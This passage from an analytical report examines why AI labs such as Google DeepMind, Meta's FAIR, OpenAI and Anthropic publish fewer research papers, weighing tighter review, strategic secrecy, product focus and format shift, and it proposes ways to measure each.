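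DeepMind defended the changes, saying it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) instead reports DeepMind as saying it was balancing research against strategic and competitive interests. Neither article mentions a denial of the embargo.

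A fixed-length embargo lowers a lab's yearly paper count only temporarily. Suppose a lab finishes ten strategic papers a month and starts a six-month embargo on 1 January. It releases none of them until July, then ten a month. Its count drops from 120 to 60 in the first year and returns to 120 in the second, even though every paper still comes out six months late. An analyst could mistake the first year's drop for a collapse in publishing, or miss the embargo by looking only at later years. If the embargo started in October instead, the count would be 90 in each of the first two years.

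The lasting loss comes from papers that are never released because of the delay. Researchers may not bother to release a paper if rivals publish the same idea during the embargo or the field moves on. If this happened to a fifth of the papers, the lab's count would settle at 96 a year.

Extra approvals can permanently reduce the number of papers a lab publishes, even if nobody decides on a policy of secrecy. DeepMind hasn't published its rejection rates, but in a hypothetical case where a paper needs approval from four people and each independently rejects one paper in ten, about a third of papers fail (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%). Researchers may also stop writing papers that they expect someone to reject. The requirement for "several approvals" could therefore reduce DeepMind's paper count more than the embargo, which got most of the attention.

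The best single testimony on motives came from Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. Hassabis spoke on the record and had no obvious reason to exaggerate a change that makes his lab less attractive to scientists, but he was talking about the industry in general and gave no figures.

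Albergotti had asked people at other leading labs whether secrecy slows AI down. They tended to say it doesn't, because researchers change employers so often that the labs might as well publish. In December 2025, Dean similarly told Hemmadi (2025) that researchers were still collaborating across companies and borders. Ideas can spread this way, but mostly to other companies that can afford to hire the people who have them.

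### Meta's review rules

Yann LeCun said in 2016 that publishing was a requirement at Facebook's AI lab. By the autumn of 2025 the lab, now called FAIR, had to put research through an additional review before publishing it. The Information learned of the new rule from two people familiar with it. Six people said some members of FAIR saw it as restricting a freedom they had previously had. The rule bothered LeCun so much that he mused to colleagues in September about quitting as the lab's chief scientist, according to two of the people.

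A Meta spokesperson quoted in heise's *FAIR* called research one of the "main pillars" of the company's new AI division and said "we have not prevented researchers from publishing". Both accounts could be true, because a review can delay a paper or discourage its authors without ending in a refusal.

Meta had also pushed FAIR to contribute more to its products and to spend less time sharing research, which can help competitors. This account therefore supports tighter review, strategic secrecy and product focus as explanations for the decline in publication.

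LeCun had other reasons to be unhappy. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* links his thoughts of leaving partly to Meta's choice of another researcher, Shengjia Zhao, as chief scientist of its superintelligence labs. LeCun also rejects the current approach to language models, on which Meta was spending the most. He has since left the company. The Decoder overstates the sourcing for the new rule. It attributes the rule to six people, but in The Information's own article only two people described the rule, while six described the reaction.

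### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they publish

In its charter, which heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates to 2018, OpenAI said that it published most of its AI research at the time but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its traditional publishing. It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

Five years later, co-founder Ilya Sutskever told The Verge that OpenAI had been "wrong" to share its research so widely. According to Fox Business, he argued that releasing AI openly makes no sense if it is going to become extremely powerful. OpenAI cited competition as well as this kind of safety concern when it withheld the details of GPT-4 that same month.

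Miles Brundage's experience is hard to reconcile with the charter, in which OpenAI said that sharing research on policy, among other areas, would become more important. Brundage worked on policy at OpenAI for more than six years, first as a researcher and finally as an adviser on how well the company and the world were preparing for AI as capable as people. He left in October 2024, partly to have more freedom to publish. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explained that OpenAI had become so prominent, and reviewed its outputs from so many angles, that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about.

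Brundage thought it was reasonable for companies to place some limits on publishing, and he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policies. But "for me the constraints have become too much," he wrote. He also wanted to be more independent and felt he had finished much of what he had set out to do. He found it hard to say which reason mattered most. OpenAI didn't respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

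His account is more reliable than most because he used his name, knew the rules from the inside and acknowledged the case for them. It is evidence that review became tighter, but not that OpenAI was keeping its methods secret for strategic reasons, since a rival can't use a paper on AI regulation to train a better model. OpenAI's prominence suggests a different motive, since anything its researchers write can look like the company's position.

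A later departure from OpenAI's economic research team fits the same pattern. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* relays a WIRED report in which anonymous insiders and experts suggested that OpenAI had become more cautious about publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. eWeek also quotes a statement defending the company, which mentions both benefits and possible disruptions. Like Brundage's papers, this work isn't core AI research, so neither case would explain a fall in papers about training methods.

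Anthropic has given the clearest account of what it withholds. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divides its research into three types. "Capabilities" research makes models better at tasks in general, and includes work on more efficient language models and better reinforcement learning. "Alignment capabilities" research develops ways to train models to be helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" tests how well those methods work and tries to understand the models. Anthropic said it generally doesn't publish capabilities research because it doesn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities.

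The first type covers most core AI research, although training with human feedback falls under the second. Outsiders can therefore tell from the policy that most of Anthropic's core research stays inside the company, but they need a count to know whether anything has changed. Anthropic was two years old when it described this policy, and because it has rarely published its capabilities research, a count can't show much of a decline.

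In 2023, Anthropic cited the danger of faster progress as its reason for limiting publication. By 2024 it also cited competition, as Albergotti had reported earlier. An outsider could test the safety reason by checking whether Anthropic publishes methods that rivals have already described openly, because releasing those would hardly speed up progress.

### Moving researchers to products

Much of the evidence for product focus comes from reorganisations, which companies usually confirm even if they dispute their significance. On 20 April 2023, Google merged its Brain team with DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that combining the talent into "one focused team" would speed up Google's progress (Alba and Love, 2023). The Washington Post described Brain as a group shaped by its researchers' interests and DeepMind as one with a top-down focus.

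A former DeepMind engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". If that experience is typical, papers would have become rarer even without new rules. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information, estimates that DeepMind's research and engineering headcount has grown by about 27% a year since 2022, so a shrinking workforce wouldn't explain the drop in papers.

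The clearest case is AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won Hassabis and John Jumper a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. On 29 July 2026, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of the AlphaFold papers' original authors to other work over the previous year. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* notes that the newspaper analysed job moves as well as talking to insiders. Its account therefore depends less on a few unhappy people than most of the testimony does.

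DeepMind confirmed the moves. Some of the researchers now work on projects built around Gemini, while others went to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent. DeepMind's strategy had been to focus each project on a concrete scientific goal, but its vice president of research, Pushmeet Kohli, told the Financial Times that "the strategy has evolved", as quoted in The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*. The lab now also builds Gemini-powered systems to help scientists with many kinds of problem. In a statement relayed by 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026), DeepMind said the moves reflected its changing scientific priorities.

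The breakup of the AlphaFold team may have been routine. DeepMind told Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, that many of the moves had happened more than a year earlier. John Moult, who co-founded the contest that AlphaFold won in 2020, wasn't surprised, because the team had done what it set out to do. Research teams often break up after they reach their goal. Several of the new projects are scientific, so their members may publish as much as before.

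AlphaFold is also an application of AI, not core AI research. A biologist-programmer who moves from protein research to Gemini may therefore start doing core research and stop publishing. The lab would then have more people working on how to train models but publish fewer papers. Product focus would explain the move, and secrecy might explain why the new work was not published.

Google reorganised again in August 2026. Hassabis moved from chief executive of DeepMind to chairman, Dean left to help launch a start-up, and Koray Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations, reporting to Pichai. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, Nolan (2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said Google was partly absorbing the lab. Google disputed this and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. One engineer had been working 60-hour weeks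 for a long time to catch up with rivals. Such workloads may affect publication as much as the reorganisation, because they leave little time to write conference papers.

Meta went through a similar change in 2025. After its Llama 4 models were poorly received, it created Meta Superintelligence Labs, bought 49% of the data company Scale AI and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge. LeCun then reported to Wang, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*, a summary of LeCun's interview with the Financial Times. FAIR's extra review began during this reorganisation, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

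The evidence is mixed on whether researchers leave because they can't publish. Tom Hurd, Zeki Data's founder, pointed out that DeepMind's trouble keeping staff coincided with its stricter publication rules. In early 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and engineers for each one who left, and by the third quarter of 2026 about two. But current and former staff also told Nolan about large pay offers, low morale and the appeal of shares in companies that were about to go public. Anthropic, which says openly that it withholds capabilities research, hired 22 people for each one who left in 2025 and was the most common destination for people leaving DeepMind. Most of the researchers who joined it can't have been looking mainly for the freedom to publish training methods.

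### Timeline of the changes

The table lists the main changes and the explanations that each account supports. "By" marks a change that may have begun before reporters revealed it.

| Date | Change | Basis | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI expects to publish less | Its charter | None of the four (safety and security) |
| December 2022 | Google tightens approval of language model papers | Anonymous staff | Tighter review |
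| February 2023 | Google holds papers until the work reaches products | Two anonymous people | Strategic secrecy and tighter review |
| March 2023 | Anthropic says it generally withholds capabilities research | Its own statement | None of the four at first (safety), then also strategic secrecy |
| March 2023 | OpenAI withholds GPT-4's technical details | Its own report | Strategic secrecy, as well as safety |
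| April 2023 | Google merges Brain and DeepMind | Company announcement | Product focus |
| October 2024 | Brundage leaves OpenAI | His own account | Tighter review |
| By April 2025 | DeepMind delays strategic papers by six months | Seven current and former scientists | Tighter review and strategic secrecy |
| By autumn 2025 | Meta adds a review for FAIR's papers | Two anonymous people | Tighter review, strategic secrecy and product focus |
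| By July 2026 | DeepMind reassigns most AlphaFold authors | Analysis of job moves, confirmed by DeepMind | Product focus |
| August 2026 | DeepMind's head of operations reports directly to Pichai | Company announcement | Product focus, though Google disputes this |

None of these people described a shift from papers to blog posts. This may be because researchers who are allowed to write blog posts have little reason to complain to a newspaper about it.

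Any comparison of the dates with the counts has to allow for the time it takes to publish. NeurIPS takes submissions around May for its December conference, so Google's February 2023 rule could have affected that year's programme, but not papers already under review elsewhere. Company-only papers became much rarer among the 100 most cited in 2023, and DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell in 2024. Both declines came after Google's rule and before anyone reported the embargo.

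The company share of papers at the five big AI conferences had peaked by 2021, so Google's and Meta's new rules can't have started its decline. The conference data end before Meta added its extra review, whose effects would show up mainly in papers from 2026 onwards.

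## Whether the data can tell the explanations apart

A new approval rule, a reorganisation and a gap in a database can all lower the same count of papers. To see how, it helps to write the number of core papers that a database lists for a lab each year as a product of six factors:

indexed core papers = researchers × results per researcher × share on core methods × share written up as papers × share cleared × share indexed

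Each share applies to whatever remains after the previous step. Product focus mainly lowers the results per researcher, because someone who spends a year preparing a product may have nothing new to report. It can also raise or lower the share on core methods. A biologist who joins the Gemini team, for example, raises it by starting to do core research. Format shift lowers the share written up as papers. Tighter review and strategic secrecy both lower the share cleared. None of the four explanations affects the share indexed, which depends on the database.

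Suppose a lab doubles its research staff while each of the other five factors falls to 0.8 of its old value. The lab's count is then 2 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.66 of what it was. The count would be about the same if the lab doubled its staff and the only other change were a fall in the share cleared to 0.33 of its old value, since 2 × 0.33 is also 0.66.

| Invented lab | Before | All five factors slip | Only clearance falls |
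|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| Results per researcher | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Share on core methods | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Share written up as papers | 80% | 64% | 80% |
| Share cleared | 90% | 72% | 29.5% |
| Share indexed | 90% | 72% | 90% |
| Indexed core papers | 65 | 42 | 42 |

Someone who sees only the count can't tell the last two columns apart, even though the lab refuses 23 finished core papers a year if all five factors slip and 113 if only clearance falls.

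Outsiders can measure few of these factors. They know the paper count, have a rough idea of the number of researchers, and can estimate the share of papers indexed by comparing the database with the lab's own website. There is almost no public evidence of the number of results per researcher, the share of results written up, or the share of papers cleared for publication. Outsiders can classify published papers by subject, but they can't infer from this how much of the lab's research is on core methods. Suppose half of the papers a lab writes are about core methods, and it clears a fifth of those and all of the rest. Core papers would then make up only 17% of what it publishes, and the lab would look as if it had lost interest in core research.

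### What each explanation predicts

Other measures can help, because the four explanations predict different changes in some of them. The table assumes that only one explanation operates at a time.

| Measure | Tighter review | Strategic secrecy | Product focus | Format shift | Where predictions coincide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total papers | Fall | Fall | Fall | Fall | All four |
| Core papers | Fall | Fall most | Usually fall | Fall | Usually all four |
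| Safety papers | Fall | Little change | Fall if safety staff move too | Fall | All except secrecy |
| Delay before posting | Longer | Longer | Little change | Little change | Review with secrecy; product focus with format shift |
| Detail per paper | Little change | Less | Little change | Little change | All except secrecy |
| Blog posts on methods | No rise | No rise | No rise | Rise | All except format shift |
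| Authors' job moves | More to employers that let them publish | The same | More to employers with open-ended research | Little change | Review with secrecy, and partly product focus |

The total number of papers is the easiest measure to count but the least useful for telling the explanations apart. Blog posts and the level of detail in each paper are more useful because each distinguishes one explanation from the others.

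Even those two can mislead. If a company requires four approvals for a paper and one for a blog post, researchers will write posts, and tighter review will look like a shift in format. A company can also apply strict review only to papers that rivals could use, as Google DeepMind reportedly did. The review and secrecy explanations then lead to the same predictions.

### An earlier decline in company research

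Economists have faced the same problem with older company labs. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi studied more than 4,000 listed American companies from 1980 to 2006 in *The decline of science in corporate R&D*. Among those that published, the average number of papers fell by about 60%, while patents across the sample roughly doubled. Part of the fall came from new companies that published little, but companies that were already publishing in the early 1980s also published about 25% fewer papers each decade.

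Arora and colleagues wanted to know whether companies were doing less research or just publishing less of it. They reasoned that a secretive company would hold back applied work first, because rivals can use it directly. Instead, the companies published about a third fewer papers in the most influential journals, which mostly carry basic research, and about as many as before in the least influential ones.

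They also looked at the prices companies paid in about 27,000 acquisitions. In the earlier years, a target with 1% more publications (weighted by citations) sold for about 0.17% more, after allowing for its patents and other assets. In the later years, publications added nothing to the price, while patents were worth as much as before. If buyers had become secretive but still valued research, they should have kept paying for it. They concluded that a change in publication practices was unlikely to be the only explanation.

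A further check is less convincing. When large companies took over smaller ones between 1997 and 2004, the acquired firms and their scientists published about a third less afterwards, which hadn't happened in earlier takeovers. The new owners may have cut the research, as the study suggests, but they could equally have kept it going and stopped the scientists from publishing it.

The argument about journals doesn't apply to AI. The transformer paper was among the most cited in its field and the most useful to Google's rivals, so a secretive AI lab would hold back its most influential work first. The number of company-only papers among the 100 most cited fell sharply in 2023, but that fall is therefore equally consistent with secrecy and with a cut in research.

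The argument about prices is more useful, because companies also buy research by hiring people. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked papers to US Census records for 42,000 AI researchers. After adjusting for inflation, pay for the best-paid 1% in industry rose from about $595,000 in 2001 to $1.9 million in 2021, while pay for the best-paid 1% in universities rose from $301,000 to $392,000.

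Companies also seem to have used papers to decide whom to hire. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, compared people whose first submission to the ICLR conference was accepted with similar people whose submission, with similar reviewer scores, was rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of six big technology companies by 2 to 6 percentage points over the next one to three years. (The six are Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft.)

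So AI research doesn't seem to have lost its value to companies the way research at older company labs did. This makes it hard to believe that labs publish less because they no longer want researchers. But they may want them mainly to build products, and both datasets end too early to cover most of the period after ChatGPT.

Worries about competitors can also reduce research itself, not just its publication. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) used 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and found that companies produce more research when their own inventions draw on it and less when rivals use it. If a lab drops a project because competitors would copy the result, its motive is secrecy, but the change appears in the formula as fewer results per researcher, just as product focus would.

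### Core and non-core papers around a rule change

One way to test for secrecy is to compare a lab's core papers with its other AI papers before and after a publication rule whose start date is known. A database gap or a hiring freeze should affect both groups, while a rule against helping rivals should mainly affect core papers.

Alphabet averaged about 860 AI papers a year in ETO's data. Suppose a fifth of them, about 170, were core, and that after a new rule, core papers fell to 110 a year while the others fell from 690 to 620. If core papers had fallen by the same 10% as the others, there would have been about 153, so 110 is 28% lower than expected. That shortfall is more than twice the standard deviation expected from chance. OpenAI publishes too few papers for this test to work.

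The test can't distinguish secrecy from core researchers moving into product work, which would produce the same gap between the two groups. It also requires a precise start date, and outsiders know only that DeepMind's embargo began before April 2025.

IBM's experience shows how such a test can go wrong. In 1989 the company changed its reward system so that scientists had to earn 25–50% of their points through patents. Patenting rose, and the company's "technical disclosures", which contained incremental findings, fell markedly. But IBM was also making its research units more commercial at the time, so the new rewards may not have been the only cause. The number of journal papers it published kept rising until 1992 and then halved by 2006, according to figures from Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi. An analyst who compared only 1988 and 1992 would have concluded that the new rewards did not harm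 publishing.

*Trade Secrets and Innovation* (Contigiani, Barankay and Hsu, 2017) had a cleaner design. Some American states adopted a legal doctrine that lets a court stop an employee from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably reveal trade secrets. The study compared the patents of inventors affected by this change with those of unaffected inventors elsewhere, and found that the stronger protection for employers harmed innovation. Employers may have partly switched from patents to secrecy. But the results also fit a different mechanism, in which inventors who find it harder to change jobs have less reason to prove themselves to other employers. If AI researchers respond in the same way, a secrecy rule would lower both the number of results and the share cleared for publication.

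Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an AI lab. It would need several years of papers on each side of a known date, all labelled as core or non-core by the same rule. Strauss and colleagues split generative AI papers into safety research and everything else, which would allow only a rough version.

### The delay between a model and its paper

An embargo should lengthen the time between a model's release and the paper on its method. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro 12 weeks before its technical report, while DeepSeek published its paper on R1 in the same month as the model. A useful series would include the release and paper dates for dozens of models from each lab.

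A measure of publication delay would also have to account for papers that are never published. Suppose a lab used to publish a method paper for eight of every ten models, three months after release, and now does so for four of every ten, after nine months. The average delay has tripled, but that average excludes the six in ten models that now have no paper. And when a recent model has no paper, nobody knows yet whether the paper is late or will never be published. The share of models with a method paper within 12 months of release avoids both problems. In this example, it falls from 80% to 40%.

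If many papers appear almost exactly six months late, an embargo is the likely reason. Irregular delays would fit slow approvals, or researchers too busy with products to finish writing.

A model's release date is a poor guide to when the research was done, though. A team might finish a technique in January, publish it in July after an embargo, and see it in a released model in October. The data would show no delay, because the paper came out three months before the model. For companies that file patents, such as Google, the filing date would be a better starting point.

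Researchers would also need a rule for what counts as a method paper. OpenAI released its GPT-4 report with the model, so the delay was zero, but the report omitted the method.

### Researchers who change employer

Economists have already followed researchers who moved from universities to companies. Miserocchi and colleagues compared computer scientists who moved to the six big technology companies with others who moved to tenure-track university jobs, for five years before and after the move. Both groups chose to change jobs, which makes them more alike than movers and people who stayed. Five years after the move, those at the companies were publishing about 46% fewer AI papers, and 65% fewer papers in other areas of computer science, relative to the university group. By a rough calculation, this amounts to about 1,050 fewer public AI papers a year.

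Akcigit and colleagues found an even larger drop. They compared researchers who left universities for any kind of company between 2004 and 2018 with those who moved between universities. Three years after the move, those who had joined companies were publishing about 65% fewer papers and receiving about 530% more patents.

Part of the drop may be a return to researchers' normal publishing rate. Miserocchi and colleagues found that people who were about to join a big company published unusually fast beforehand, either because companies hired people during productive periods or because researchers wrote more papers to get hired. If so, some of them would have slowed down wherever they worked.

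It is uncertain why the remaining drop occurred. Miserocchi and colleagues speculate that companies mostly replaced public research with internal research, citing the increase in patents. But patent applications describe inventions publicly, so a move from papers to patents is partly a change in the form of publication. Papers on language processing also fell less than papers in other areas of AI. If secrecy were the main reason, one might expect them to have fallen most, since language research was becoming very valuable to these companies. The people who joined companies also became more likely to write highly cited AI papers.

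Neither study measures a decline in openness. Miserocchi and colleagues needed five years of papers after each move and had data up to 2023, so nobody in that comparison moved later than 2018. These people joined companies during what many now remember as the open era, and they still published much less than they would have at a university. To test whether labs have become stricter, someone would have to repeat the comparison for people who joined after 2022 and see whether the drop had grown.

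In Akcigit and colleagues' data, industry employed 48% of AI researchers in 2001 and 68% in 2019, while its share of AI papers rose only from 27% to 32%. The average industry researcher therefore wrote about 40% as many papers as the average university researcher in 2001 and about 22% as many in 2019. This decline happened before ChatGPT, as did the fall in papers per job posting that Page and Heston found. The data cover every kind of company, and someone who wrote a few AI papers and then became a manager may still count as a researcher.

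Moves between AI labs would test the effect of publication rules more directly, because the person's field and type of employer stay the same. There doesn't seem to be a published study of such moves. It would need job histories and publication lists for a few hundred people, ideally including moves in both directions between a strict lab and a more open one. Moves in both directions may be hard to find. Fortune (2025) reported an estimate by the venture capital firm SignalFire that DeepMind's engineers were almost 11 times more likely to leave for Anthropic than Anthropic's were to leave for DeepMind.

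Another comparison uses people who work for a company and a university at the same time. *I, Google* (Yue, 2023) identified 3,965 such AI researchers and compared the papers each wrote with company teams and with university teams. Papers with company involvement received 12–44% more citations, depending on the method, and were more often about language processing and less often about medicine or physics. The study examined how companies affect research, not whether they withhold it, but its design would suit that question well. If someone's university papers continued as before in 2023 while their Google papers stopped, a general loss of productivity couldn't be the reason.

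### Labs that kept publishing

If some labs had changed their rules and others had not, the labs that hadn't would show what would have happened without the change. DeepSeek still publishes detailed reports, but it is a poor comparison because it was founded in 2023 and has no record from before ChatGPT. It also gives away its models, so it has less to protect. Universities have a longer record, but their researchers aren't diverted to work on products.

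It may be better to compare models from the same company, since OpenAI and Google disclose more about their downloadable models than about their main ones. Part of this difference is weak evidence for any of the explanations, because anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters.

OpenAI published the chip time for its gpt-oss models, even though nobody could have worked it out from the weights. The company evidently had the staff to write the figure down and a format to publish it in. A deliberate choice to withhold the same figure for its main models would therefore explain its absence, but product focus and format shift do not. This comparison is strong evidence about single details in model reports, but much weaker evidence about research papers, which take months to write.

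### Missing papers, blogs and code

To test for format shift, a researcher could list results that a lab is known to have and search for each one in all public sources. The list might come from features of released models, product announcements and talks by staff. For each result, the researcher would record whether the lab had explained it in a paper, explained it in a blog post or code, mentioned it without explanation, or published nothing about it.

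MetaP, the Llama 4 training technique that Meta named but didn't explain, would go in the third group. Format shift would account for the missing papers if most of them appeared as full explanations in posts or code, but not if most were like MetaP.

Delaney and colleagues did part of this work for safety research by searching the labs' websites as well as arXiv. But they used the websites to find more papers, and didn't include results the labs released in other forms.

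A search of this kind would overstate the importance of format shift, because it can include only results that outsiders have heard of. It would miss any training method that a lab never mentions. Former employees could name some of these methods, but confidentiality agreements usually stop them.

### Other changes at the same time

ChatGPT's release complicates all of these tests. Within five months, Google had tightened its reviews, told staff to hold papers back and merged Brain with DeepMind, so review, secrecy and product focus all increased at about the same time. A yearly count of papers can't separate their effects, and doing so would be hard even with a monthly count, because some papers take months longer than others to appear.

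ChatGPT also attracted many more people to the field. Maganur and Kejriwal describe an unprecedented surge in arXiv's AI category after ChatGPT's release. They found that academics and companies wrote papers together much less often than if authors had teamed up at random. Most of the new academic papers therefore have no company author, which lowers the company share.

Conferences have the same problem, and organisers may also accept a smaller fraction of papers when submissions rise. If a lab submitted 400 papers every year and its acceptance rate fell from 25% to 20%, its count of accepted papers would drop from 100 to 80, even though it had released as much work as before. Counting preprints as well would reveal that its output had not fallen.

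The merger of Google Brain and DeepMind changed the affiliations listed on papers. Google had about 13 times as many papers as DeepMind in Epoch AI's data, so if a tenth of Google's papers had listed DeepMind instead, DeepMind's total would have more than doubled. A study of DeepMind that ignored this could show a surge in publishing while its researchers were describing tighter rules on publishing. Counting all of Alphabet's papers together avoids the problem.

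Researchers also leave for start-ups and rival labs, and the most productive authors may be the easiest to poach. Suppose ten people who each lead two papers a year leave DeepMind for Anthropic, which generally doesn't publish capabilities research. The two labs' combined output could fall by up to 20 papers a year without either lab changing its publication rules. A start-up may not publish at all in its first years. To correct for these moves, an analyst would have to track individual researchers as well as companies.

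### Why review and secrecy are so hard to separate

The review and secrecy explanations are both right when a company rejects a paper in review because rivals could use it. Google's standard review, for example, has long included a check that papers don't give away trade secrets.

Outsiders also can't see how many papers internal review stops. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), which covers about 60,700 AI researchers, found that those in industry wrote the fewest papers a year. A footnote suggests that internal reviews like Google's may be one reason, but the study had data only on published papers.

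Companies keep records that would help tell the explanations apart. After Google forced out Timnit Gebru, co-lead of its Ethical AI team, in December 2020, some of its employees published figures on internal reviews. Google had said its teams must allow two weeks for review. According to Vice, the employees' figures showed that most approvals came just before the deadline and 41% came after it. Gebru and several colleagues had submitted a paper on the risks of large language models on 7 October, and Google approved it the next day.

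The same case shows how little such records may reveal about motives. An approval log would show only that Google had cleared the paper within a day. Managers later told the authors to retract the paper or remove their names. According to the employees' letter, as quoted by VentureBeat (2020), Google's leaders gave no written feedback. Someone read criticisms of the paper to Gebru from a confidential document. Dean said in an email to staff that the paper ignored relevant research and that the authors had submitted it at short notice, while Gebru's supporters called Google's actions censorship.

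A complete set of records would include every paper that researchers submitted for review, with its subject, the dates, the decision and the reason. If the clearance rate fell from 90% to 50% for papers on training methods and stayed at 90% for the rest, secrecy would be the likely explanation. An equal fall for every subject would point to a heavier review process. The recorded reason may be unreliable, because a manager who refuses a paper for competitive reasons can write that it needs more experiments.

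Researchers also adapt to the rules by holding back papers they expect the company to refuse. Suppose they used to submit 100 papers a year and the company cleared 90. After a few refusals, they submit only the 50 that seem likely to be cleared, and the company clears 48. The clearance rate has risen from 90% to 96%, while the number of cleared papers has nearly halved. The records would therefore also have to cover papers that researchers planned but never wrote, perhaps through a confidential staff survey.

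Labs could publish some of this without revealing any research. It would be enough to start by reporting each year how many papers staff submitted for review, how many the company cleared, how many it refused, and how long a typical decision took, with separate figures for core papers and the rest.
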